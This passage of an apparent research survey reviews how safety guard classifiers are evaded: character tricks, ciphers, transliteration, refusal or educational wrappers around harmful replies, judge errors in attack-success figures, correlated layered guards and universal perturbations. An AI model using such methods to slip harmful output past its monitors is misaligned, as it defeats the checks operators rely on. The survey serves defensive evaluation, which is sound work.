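To test one explanation of the role-play results, the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic. Granite Guardian had missed at most 2% of harmful requests in the original template, though it also flagged nearly all harmless requests in most versions of that template. With the reworded template, the four Granite Guardian models missed between 29% and 98% of harmful requests, and ShieldGemma 9B's miss rate rose from 33% to 80%. The researchers conclude that developers may have trained these guards on the original attack or something close to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) likewise found that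 most of the ten guards it tested did much worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

### Whether the protected model can still answer

For an attack to succeed, the protected model must still understand the altered prompt. Bassani and Sanchez did not test this by sending their altered prompts to a protected model. They say only that most language models can read the typos, disguises and ciphers they used.

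Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five general-purpose models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, in plain form and in six altered forms. He classified each answer as harmful help, safe handling, misunderstanding or unclear. The models gave harmful help on 23% of the plain requests, mostly because Mistral 7B rarely refused.

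| Form of the request | Misunderstood | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Added emoji | 0.1% | 20.3% |
| Invisible characters | 0.7% | 17.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Symbol substitution | 36.5% | 2.4% |
| Encoded text | 65.6% | 0.1% |

In Maddula's tests, models gave harmful help 343 times on plain requests but never on the encoded versions of those requests. Some models said they had decoded the text, then answered an unrelated harmless question. When the requests contained invisible characters instead, the models still gave harmful answers in 240 of the 343 cases. Maddula warns that his automatic grader may have counted too many misunderstandings for the less readable forms, and he sampled each prompt only once. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers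 to at most 1.5% of encoded requests, although ordinary refusals may partly explain the low rate.

A guard's failure on ciphers does little damage if it protects a small model, but larger models can read much more enciphered text. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, lost 33% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 8% when it could reason at length. In the transcripts they checked, Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

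Complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of harmful prompts past Anthropic's private classifiers, but they also cut the protected models' accuracy by about a third. For an open guard in front of a strong model, typos, look-alike characters and mild disguises are probably the bigger problem, because the attacker loses so little by using them.

### Why the changes work

Researchers offer three explanations, and none has had a clean test on safety guards.

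The most mechanical explanation is that a model's vocabulary has a single token for many common words, but an altered word may split into several rare ones. *NormDetect (2026)* measured this on classifiers that try to recognise AI-written text. Documents with look-alike characters averaged 489 tokens, and 327 after the researchers restored the ordinary letters. Invisible characters raised the average from 279 to 506. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a safety guard's failure this splitting causes. It cannot fully explain the failures, since Maddula's small models understood text with invisible characters almost perfectly. A trade press article, Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, says that a guard's tokeniser may also discard hidden text before the guard can classify it, but gives no test.

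Another possible explanation is that guards see too few altered examples in training. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of attacks that insert instructions into a model's input, claims this without testing it. Bassani and Sanchez suggest a similar explanation for ciphers, since most of the guards were trained on data derived from one older collection of conversations, which is unlikely to contain encoded text.

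*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes an open 0.6-billion-parameter guard model for Russian and English. It reports that an early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed as if on the wrong keyboard layout. The training examples had used a slightly different character mapping from the test. After the developers matched the mappings and rebalanced the altered examples, the miss rate was 12.5% at the same model size. In an earlier experiment, removing the altered examples from training raised the miss rate from 36% to 63%. The versions compared also differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but such changes at a fixed model size are hard to explain without the training data.

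The remaining explanation is that the guard can't decode what the protected model can. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) calls this resource asymmetry. Operators need a guard that uses less compute than the model it protects, since otherwise they could use the guard as the main model. An attacker can exploit the difference. Zhu's results show this gap in decoding ability between small and large chat models, but the small model was not a guard.

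*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives a more direct test on a related kind of detector, a probe that checks a model's internal activity for signs of harm. The probes scored about 60%, where guessing scores 50%, on text in five ciphers that the underlying model could not read. In versions of the model fine-tuned on the ciphers, the study reports detection close to the plain-text level of 99.9%. This suggests that a detector can't find harm in text it can't decode, and that training can add the ability to decode particular ciphers.

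### Newer guards and other languages

Oblakov's team also compared 15 guards, including several from 2025 and 2026, on Russian requests. They altered 345 harmful requests in eight fixed ways, such as adding random capitals, inserting symbols and rewriting informally. The table shows eight of the guards.

| Guard | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
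| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 13% | 24% | 8% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 24% |

Newer guards still lose accuracy on altered prompts, though less than many of the older ones did in English. The two tests used different prompts, and Bassani and Sanchez let the attacker choose the most effective variant, so we can't tell from these figures whether guards have improved. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests after they were altered, but it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones, which again looks like a reaction to odd text.

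Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian prompts themselves and used them while developing their guard, so their results probably overstate its performance. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to a guard. Even on this set, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 31% of harmful requests after informal rewriting, a change it had not seen in training.

Language alone seems to matter less than the choice of guard, at least for widely spoken languages. *YuFeng-XGuard (2026)* reports scores for ten languages. Qwen3Guard 8B in its looser mode ranges from 82.7 in Chinese to 91.1 in Arabic, while Llama Guard 4 ranges from 60.9 to 72.1. The texts were not altered to evade a guard.

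Guards that watch AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, may behave differently. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to flag too much in languages other than English. The open models that flagged too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Neither problem appeared in English tests. The researchers could not read Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on automatic checks of those translations.

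Transliteration, or writing a language in another alphabet, may expose a larger weakness than translation. *Minionese (2026)* found that it got harmful answers from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B in 99% of attempts for Hindi and Korean, but 0% for French, which already uses the Latin alphabet. Training data for guards can leave the same gap. *HaloGuard 1.0 (2026)*, which describes an open guard with training data in 46 languages, instructed its translation system to write Hindi only in its native script. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters online, and how well HaloGuard handles this is an open question. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which was trained on transliterated Russian, missed 8% of harmful requests in that form and 4% in plain Russian.

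### Cleaning up text before classification

An operator can normalise text, or convert it to a standard form, before the guard reads it. A normaliser can delete invisible characters, collapse extra spaces and replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters, and some also correct spelling. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning the input might reduce the problem with typos, but they did not test this, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro ships without a normaliser. The measurements of normalisation come from detectors of AI-written text, which face the same character tricks.

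Normalisation restores much of the performance those detectors lose. *Attacking Only Half the Data (2026)* reports that inserting invisible characters made one detector wrongly label 98.5% of human texts as AI-written, and that normalisation reduced this to 1%. Normalisation returned detection of AI text with look-alike characters to between 86% and 104% of its original level, except where the attack had also swapped words.

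Unicode's standard normalization procedure, NFKC, does not convert look-alike letters from other alphabets. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that an attack using these letters succeeded 41% of the time with or without NFKC, so the researchers had to add a table of substitutions. A bigger table isn't necessarily better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the full official list of confusable characters removed 98% of the substitutions, compared with 62% for a short hand-picked list. But the full list also raised false positives on unaltered human text for four of nine detectors, while the short list raised them for none.

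*NormDetect* reports no added false positives among 7,521 human documents, but notes that a fixed table also rewrites characters in web addresses, computer code and names. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would do much more damage on a service with Russian users, because it would garble ordinary Russian. Spelling correction also changed some valid commands in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, while Unicode normalisation left ordinary typos in place.

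The stage at which developers normalise text also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara (2026)* tested this on one AI-text detector. Training on raw text, including altered characters, gave detection rates of 86% for look-alike characters and 74% for invisible ones. Normalising new text before classification raised both rates to 97%. Normalising the training text removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

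If these results carry over to safety guards, normalisation would remove most of the simple character tricks, but not veiled expressions, role-play or added tokens made of ordinary characters. An operator who normalises text for the guard should probably send the same normalised text to the protected model, even though this will change some users' code or names.

### Guard size or training data

The comparisons so far don't separate guard size from training data. In the Russian test, altering the prompts raised Qwen3Guard's miss rate by 7 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 9 at 4 billion and 7 at 8 billion. The larger versions did better overall, but altered prompts raised their miss rates by about as much. YuFeng-XGuard's miss rate rose by 19 points at 0.6 billion and 11 at 8 billion. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, both sizes of ShieldGemma missed 64% of prompts with disguised keywords.

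Guard models of the same size can differ widely in how well they handle small changes to a prompt. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B both have about 8 billion parameters, but Llama Guard 2 missed 50% of prompts with typos and Llama Guard 3 missed 20%, though its underlying language model had also changed. NVIDIA's "defensive" variant shares a base model with the original Llama Guard and missed 24% of prompts with typos, compared with 48% for the original. Part of that gain came from strictness, since the variant flagged 49% of harmless prompts with symbol substitution and the original flagged 12%. For typos and disguised keywords, training seems to matter at least as much as size. Size may matter more for ciphers, but neither Bassani and Sanchez nor Oblakov's team tested the largest open guards, such as the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

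Oblakov and colleagues added training data in six rounds. They repeatedly found that reducing misses on altered harmful requests increased false alarms on altered harmless ones, and vice versa. They kept the guard model at 0.6 billion parameters throughout, so they could not tell whether it needed different data or more capacity.

Repeating those rounds at 4 and 8 billion parameters would do much to answer the question. Each size would need one version trained with altered examples, both harmful and harmless, and one trained without them. The testers would then measure the harm gap using alterations absent from all the training data. They would also test whether each base model, before any safety training, could decode the altered text, and whether the protected model could still answer it. If larger guards had a better trade-off between misses and false alarms, capacity would be the main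 limit. If large guards trained only on plain text still failed on alterations that their base models could decode, the problem would be the training data.

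## Whether response classifiers judge content or tone

The tests in the previous section altered the user's prompt, but a guard can also misclassify the reply. A response classifier should label a reply by its content. Working instructions for a crime are harmful even if the reply opens with an apology, carries a disclaimer or takes the form of a story. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 changed how harmful replies sound without removing the harm, then checked whether the classifiers' labels changed.

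How much tone affects a response classifier depends on the model. Adding a short refusal to the start of harmful replies makes WildGuard miss more than half of those it would otherwise catch, while similar additions hardly affect gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. Researchers also use these models as judges to count how many attacks succeeded, so a model that responds to tone can distort published safety figures as well as let harmful replies through.

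### Why a refusal can look like safety

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, including features that have nothing to do with harm. Developers often get safe replies to harmful prompts from a chatbot trained to refuse, and harmful replies from a model without that training. Nearly every refusal in the data is then labeled safe, so a classifier can do well in training partly by detecting refusals.

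*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many refusals are labelled harmful in guard training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, and none of those refusals is labelled harmful. In the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. These guards were trained on almost no examples of replies that decline and then supply the material anyway.

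Other features may work the same way. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, and that an offer of other help often follows a refusal. They also explain why ordinary tests miss the problem. If 80% of the safe replies in a human-labelled test set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the humans most of the time.

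The explanation is less well supported for disclaimers and fiction. Novels describe crimes without helping anyone commit them, so a classifier could plausibly learn that stories are safe, but nobody appears to have counted how often guard datasets label fiction as safe.

A pattern in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained two language models on the same data to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and checked which misleading features each one relied on. They confirmed nine for one model and six for the other.

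Feng and Zang's team therefore tested guards by inserting a short refusal into harmful replies. They counted a reply as a bypass if any of three refusal phrases switched the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they inserted three sentences that did not refuse anything. The table shows bypass rates for 282 harmful replies from WildGuard's test set, with the insertion at the start. Each figure is the published rate divided by the share of replies the guard caught unaltered.

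| Guard | Cleared after a refusal phrase | Cleared after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 56% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 29% | 7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 21% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 12% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 8% | 7% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 8% | 5% |

The refusal phrases affected NVIDIA's two Nemotron guards little more than the control sentences did. Their training data, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that explain risks or redirect the conversation as well as refusing. This fits the training-data explanation, although the guards differ in other ways and the team counted refusal labels only in the datasets behind WildGuard and GuardReasoner. Reasoning before the verdict does not seem to protect a guard, since GuardReasoner does this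 and was among the most affected.

Llama Guard 3 8B looks robust in the table, but it did much worse when the refusal came at the end of the reply. On a second test set, from Aegis2, adding a refusal at the end caused the model to miss 47% of the harmful replies it had caught without the refusal. The experiment had no control for that position, so some of the effect may come from adding any sentence there.

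WildGuard seems to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to particular words. A fragment of a refusal led it to clear 5% of all harmful replies, a complete refusal 21%, and a complete refusal with an apology 38%. Feng and colleagues then identified and switched off the attention heads and neurons (internal components of the model) most associated with this error, which were 8.6% of the total in WildGuard. The share cleared with a complete refusal and apology fell from 38% to 3%, and WildGuard still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. However, they tuned and tested this repair on the same three phrases, so it may work less well on refusals worded differently.

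### Four judges and a change of style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style more broadly on ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 8B and the judge from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection that three people had labelled. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a formal news report or a story. A human annotator then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases.

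In a separate test, the researchers did not change the replies but added harmless text around them. Their appendix shows that this text was a long refusal, with several sentences or paragraphs about why some topics are off limits. The table gives the share of harmful replies each judge missed.

| Judge | Unaltered | News style | Story style | Refusal text after | Refusal text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
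| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 24% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 harmful replies, each reply accounts for two percentage points. Rewriting the replies as stories made HarmBench's judge miss twelve more, which is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard missed five more. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but its table gives 0.10.) Even if no reply changed in the other direction, a two-sided test would give WildGuard's increase a p-value of about 0.06. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful replies when they were rewritten as stories, but it flagged 18% of harmless ones, up from 12%. Rewriting replies as bulleted lists changed little for any judge.

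A story may also contain less usable detail than the reply it came from. The only rewritten example that Eiras and Zemour's team print turns a list of methods into atmospheric prose. Annotators can reasonably call both versions harmful, but the story gives a classifier less evidence of harm, so part of the 24-point rise for HarmBench's judge could reflect content rather than tone.

The added refusals leave the harmful text intact, so that objection doesn't apply to them. WildGuard labelled all 100 replies safe. HarmBench's judge still detected harmful replies with the shorter additions, but its miss rate rose to 94% when the researchers extended the closing text to thousands of characters.

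Directly telling the judge that the reply was safe barely worked on the four purpose-built models. It did work on Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter general-purpose judge, which then missed 90% of harmful replies and flagged 90% of harmless ones. That is closer to swapping the two labels than to becoming lenient. (A related weakness, in which added text leads a guard to grade the wrong part of its input, is the subject of *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026).)

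Eiras and colleagues had no control with neutral text of the same length, so their results don't show whether the classifiers reacted to the refusals or to the added length. A refusal alone is probably enough to change WildGuard's verdict, since one short phrase had a large effect in Feng's test and a control sentence had almost none. Length seems to matter more for HarmBench's judge. Neither explanation accounts for why ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful replies when the refusal came only at the end.

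### Nine wrappers and a noise floor

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more tightly controlled test in *Style Over Substance*. They added fixed text, which they call wrappers, before or after 600 JailbreakBench replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. Each wrapper is one or a few sentences long. Six make a harmful reply sound safe, and three make a refusal sound dangerous. The reply itself never changes, which avoids the risk of a rewriting model removing its content.

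Eight judges labelled every reply with and without each wrapper that applied to it. They were a keyword filter, GPT-4o-mini with two different grading prompts, three other general chat models, and two open guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. The researchers also ran most judges three times on the unwrapped replies to measure how often a judge's label changed on identical text. They call this rate the noise floor and count a wrapper's effect only if it is larger.

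The table shows the six wrappers meant to make harmful replies sound safe. Each figure is a bypass rate.

| Addition to a harmful reply | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Reflection on ethics | 3.6% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Imitation of a reasoning process | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Moralising close | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim of an educational setting | 12.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
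| Token refusal | 8.3% | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Noise floor | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Wrapping replies in a token refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 58 of the 291 replies it had flagged (19.9%). When the researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each wrapped reply, the flip rate was 18.2%, so most of the flips are not random. The same token refusal flipped 0.4% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.7% for Qwen-Plus. DeepSeek-Chat's flip rate was 3.5%, which is below its noise floor of 4.8%.

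Among the open guards, gpt-oss-safeguard's results never rose above its own noise. Llama Guard 4 had caught 277 harmful replies, but it cleared 34 of them when a preface claimed an educational purpose. Counting the replies it had already missed, its false negative rate rose from about 8% to about 19%. Rerunning the guard would not help much, since 11.9% of replies flipped on all three attempts. The flips were uneven across subjects, with 14 of 40 replies about privacy violations flipping and none of 15 about malware, though these groups are small.

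Whether this counts as judging by tone depends on the wrapper. The first four in the table only comment on the reply, while the educational preface and the token refusal make new claims. Across all the comment-only wrappers, including one applied to refusals, Llama Guard 4 changed 1.7% of its correct verdicts and GPT-4o-mini changed 2.1%. Both rates are above the noise floors, but no individual wrapper of this kind had a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction after correction for multiple tests. There is therefore much stronger evidence that false claims about a reply can mislead these two judges than that tone alone can. The distinction matters little to an operator, because the harmful text is still there in either case.

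Changing GPT-4o-mini's grading prompt cut the effect of the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. The first prompt already instructed the model to grade content and to treat a refusal followed by usable detail as unsafe. The second was shorter and instructed it to ignore tone and framing and look only for actionable harm. The token refusal had almost no effect on gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the first prompt as its policy, so a weak prompt does not make every model vulnerable.

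Two people checked a sample of the flips and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90 of 100. In the other ten, JailbreakBench had labelled the replies as refusals although they contained usable harmful material. One annotator was an author of the paper, and the other labelled only 40 of the 145 items in the sample. About 60% of the replies also end mid-sentence, because the original collection capped their length.

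### Why the two studies differ

*Know Thy Judge* suggests that judges are fragile, and the later *Style Over Substance* suggests that most are stable, but the two studies tested no model in common. *Style Over Substance* did not test ShieldGemma, HarmBench's judge, or WildGuard, which had the worst result in *Know Thy Judge*. Llama Guard is the only model family in both studies, but *Know Thy Judge* tested version 3 with 8 billion parameters and *Style Over Substance* tested version 4 with 12 billion.

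The studies also added different amounts of text. Zhou and Ye's team added one or a few sentences and did not vary the length. Eiras and Zemour's team added whole paragraphs, and HarmBench's judge went from missing 12% to missing 94% as the closing text grew. A guard that withstands one added sentence could fail against several paragraphs, but nobody has tested this on gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 3 missed 28% of harmful replies with long refusals before and after them, and Llama Guard 4 missed 19% with a one-sentence preface. Because the added text differed, these figures don't show that the newer version is better.

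The reliability of the smaller numbers depends on sample size. If a guard changes none of its verdicts on 50 harmful replies, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be about 6%, while no changes in 300 would put the likely ceiling near 1%. Eiras and colleagues published no error bars because they ran every judge at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Zhou's team used the same setting through online services and still found that judges contradicted themselves on identical text. Noise could explain a change of one or two replies for Llama Guard 3, but the effect on WildGuard is far too large for that.

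Feng's results help reconcile the two studies. Feng tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 with even shorter additions than Zhou's. WildGuard still failed badly, while most of the other guards' results changed little when the text was added at the start of a reply. The choice of guard therefore explains much of the disagreement, and text length probably explains some of the rest.

All three studies edited finished replies. An attacker must instead get the protected model to write in the misleading style. An attacker can easily ask for a story, but the studies did not measure how often a model would surround harmful instructions with paragraphs of refusal.

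### How a misled judge changes safety figures

When researchers report an attack success rate, a judge has usually decided which replies were harmful. The judge's errors pass into the result. If a system's true attack success rate is $a$, and the judge has a false negative rate $m$ and a false positive rate $f$, the measured rate is

$$\hat{a} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

The error rates that Eiras measured for HarmBench's judge show that a change in style can make a less safe system appear safer. The judge missed 12% of harmful replies and flagged 22% of harmless ones when the replies were unaltered, but missed 36% and flagged 14% when they were stories. If a system answers plainly and gives harmful replies to 40% of attacks, the judge would label about 48% of its replies harmful. If another answers in stories and gives harmful replies to 50% of attacks, the judge would label 39% harmful. Each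 error rate is based on only 50 replies, so these figures are rough.

Researchers who know the miss rate $m$ and false-positive rate $f$ can solve the equation for the true rate $a$, but only if they measured $m$ and $f$ on replies in the same style. No correction was possible for WildGuard with refusal text on both sides, because its rates were $m=1$ and $f=0$, which give a measured rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

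Style also affects comparisons between models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 general-purpose models which of two replies was safer. When the replies were identical except for an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic one by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R tended to prefer the other. When the replies came from different models, a more realistic case, adding an apology to one model's replies shifted its win rate by up to 15 points. The judges that agreed best with human annotators were not reliably the hardest to sway. A panel of three judges with offsetting biases was more stable, though apologies still affected it.

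Such errors occur in practice. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used an existing judge to filter out refusals and found that it also counted partial refusals and refusals followed by general information on the harmful topic. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and checked the new version against their own reading. This kind of checking is harder at scale. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses about 14.3 million verdicts from two language models, chosen partly because simple rules handle soft refusals and compliance after a safety preface poorly.

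A judge can also make a system look less safe than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to attacks and found that the reported success of many attacks was inflated by harmless replies that a judge had flagged. On a balanced set of these replies, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's, did little better than chance. But the annotators saw only replies that another automatic judge had flagged. This excluded easy refusals, which would have raised the four judges' accuracy, and every harmful reply that the first judge missed. The study can therefore show that judges overstate attack success, but not how often tone causes them to understate it.

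Zhou and Ye's team looked for the effect in safety rankings of four chatbots but could not confirm it. The eight judges all agreed on only 55.5% of unwrapped replies and disagreed about which chatbot was safest. Most of the rankings changed when the researchers resampled the unwrapped replies. Adding wrappers changed some rankings further, but no more than resampling alone could have.

### Testing current guards

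Researchers have only partly tested the guards that operators would choose today. Feng tested Qwen3Guard with short refusals, and Zhou tested Llama Guard 4 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard with short wrappers. None of the three studies included Shieldstral, Granite Guardian or the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

A decisive test would give all of these guards, including WildGuard as a known weak case, the same several hundred harmful replies. Testers would add refusals, disclaimers and educational claims of several lengths before and after the reply, with neutral text of the same lengths as a control. If neutral text caused as many misses as refusals, the guard would be overlooking the harmful passage in a long text. If only the refusals caused misses, the pattern that Feng found in the training data would be the likelier problem, and developers could try adding labelled examples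 of replies that refuse and then comply.

The set would also need harmless replies with the same additions, to identify guards that flag every disclaimer. Fiction needs a separate test, since rewriting a reply as fiction changes its content. Testers could ask models to write both harmful and harmless stories, then have annotators mark whether each story is harmful and whether it contains usable instructions. Each guard should judge every text several times, and annotators should label a random sample of the replies that the guards cleared, to find harmful ones they missed.

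## Whether a guard and a model together stop adapted attacks

Adding a guard to a language model stops most attacks designed for the model alone. Attackers who adapt to the guard then regain much of their lost success, and in some tests all of it. The guard's error rates alone don't determine how much protection remains, because an attack fails if either the model refuses or the guard blocks the answer.

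### What an attack has to get past

McKenzie and colleagues describe a pipeline as a function wrapped around a model. Let $m(q)$ be the model's answer to the prompt $q$. An input classifier gives the prompt the score $s_{\text{in}}(q)$, an output classifier gives the answer the score $s_{\text{out}}(m(q))$, and each has its own threshold. The pipeline then returns

$$P(q)=\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } s_{\text{in}}(q)<\tau_{\text{in}} \text{ and } s_{\text{out}}(m(q))<\tau_{\text{out}},\\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

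An attacker with a harmful request $q_0$ needs a rewritten prompt $q'$ that scores below the first threshold. The answer to $q'$ must score below the second threshold and still be a useful reply to $q_0$. McKenzie's team judge the answer against $q_0$, so an attack fails if it passes both guards by dropping the harmful content.

The attacker writes the prompt $q'$ but can affect the output guard's score only through the model's response. The prompt must therefore avoid being flagged by the input guard and also make the model produce text that the output guard misclassifies.

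### How much a second guard adds

Layering looks strong because miss rates multiply when errors are independent. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful texts, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. But the two guards may miss the same texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general rule for two safeguards that check the same text and have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

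$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two guards each miss 10% of attack texts and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is $0.01+0.09\rho$. That is 1% if the errors are unrelated, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if the guards always miss the same texts. At a correlation of 0.5, the second guard still stops 45% of what passes the first, compared with 90% if the errors are unrelated.

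The 10% ceiling holds only for a fixed list of texts. An attacker who knows which texts both guards miss will send only those, and all of them will get through. An attacker who can rewrite a prompt until it passes raises both miss rates, so the ceiling given by the formula can rise as high as 100%.

An input classifier and an output classifier may miss the same attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another alphabet. If the input classifier can't parse it, the output classifier probably can't either, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to miss rates in an Indian deployment.

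*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports tests of 19 published attacks and 15 defences, alone and in combination, which allow a rough check of whether real guards make independent errors. Against five attacks chosen as representative, Llama Guard placed after the model left 33% of the original attack success, and WildGuard left 29%. If their errors were independent, the two guards together would have left about 10%, but they left 16%. Adding GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard reduced this only to 12%, whereas independent errors would have left less than 3%.

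Guards on both sides of the model did better. Two input guards left 18% of attack success and two output guards left 16%. All four together left about 5%, roughly twice what independence predicts. (These predictions multiply averages over several attacks and two models, so they are approximate.)

Some of the overlap may arise because certain harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and attacked each one separately with the same 100 harmful requests. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include a dedicated guard model, the correlation in which requests succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so these results show no shared weakness beyond what the attack produced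 by itself. Adjusting for how easy each request was to get answered removed 71% of the association.

That comparison shows which requests are vulnerable behind both safeguards. Because each safeguard faced prompts written for it alone, the comparison doesn't show whether they miss the same text, which is what the formula requires. Neither measurement predicts what happens when someone attacks the whole stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked it, they succeeded more often than the separate results implied, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%.

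The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. Of the seven safeguards, an 8-billion-parameter guard model reduced this to 3%, another reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. One of those five, a filter for improbable text, had blocked every prompt from an older attack that appends odd-looking strings, but it blocked none of the 100 fluent prompts. A safeguard that attackers can evade this way adds false alarms without improving protection.

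The guard model's own result also depended on the attack. A second method got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The first attack's 3% success rate may also understate the guard's weakness, because the guard took a lot of compute to run and the attack could check its prompts against it only at intervals.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a fixed addition that works on many texts, and what makes it serious is the order of two phrases in its definition. Write $\delta$ for the added text, $x$ for a harmful text, and $g$ for the guard's verdict, with 0 for "safe". An ordinary weakness means that for every $x$ there is some $\delta$ that works:

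$$\forall x\;\exists \delta:\; g(\delta x)=0.$$

A universal perturbation means that there is one $\delta$ that works for every $x$:

$$\exists \delta\;\forall x:\; g(\delta x)=0.$$

An attacker has to search again for each text when using text-specific perturbations, but needs only one search for a universal perturbation. Mangaokar and colleagues define a universal perturbation as one that works for every possible reply, but real perturbations only approximate this. Tests therefore measure how often a perturbation works on texts that were not used to find it.

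Universality matters most for output guards, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what the model will write. An addition that works on only one reply is therefore of little use.

A universal perturbation that always gets past a guard also makes that guard useless. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks, with independent errors, together miss 1%. If a perturbation raises the second guard's miss rate to 100%, the pair misses 10%, the same as the first guard alone, and any correlation between their errors no longer matters. If the attacker has such a perturbation for each guard and can use both at once, only the model's own refusals can stop the attack.

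Because the definition claims that something exists, one example proves it, whereas a failed search shows only that this search failed. (Anthropic's "universal jailbreak" is a broader idea, since it has to defeat the whole system.)

The attack in *PRP* makes the protected model include a universal perturbation in its reply, which the output guard then processes. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 2024.

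| Protected model and attack | No guard | Guard, original attack | Guard, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, automated search | 90% | 14–16% | 55–73% |
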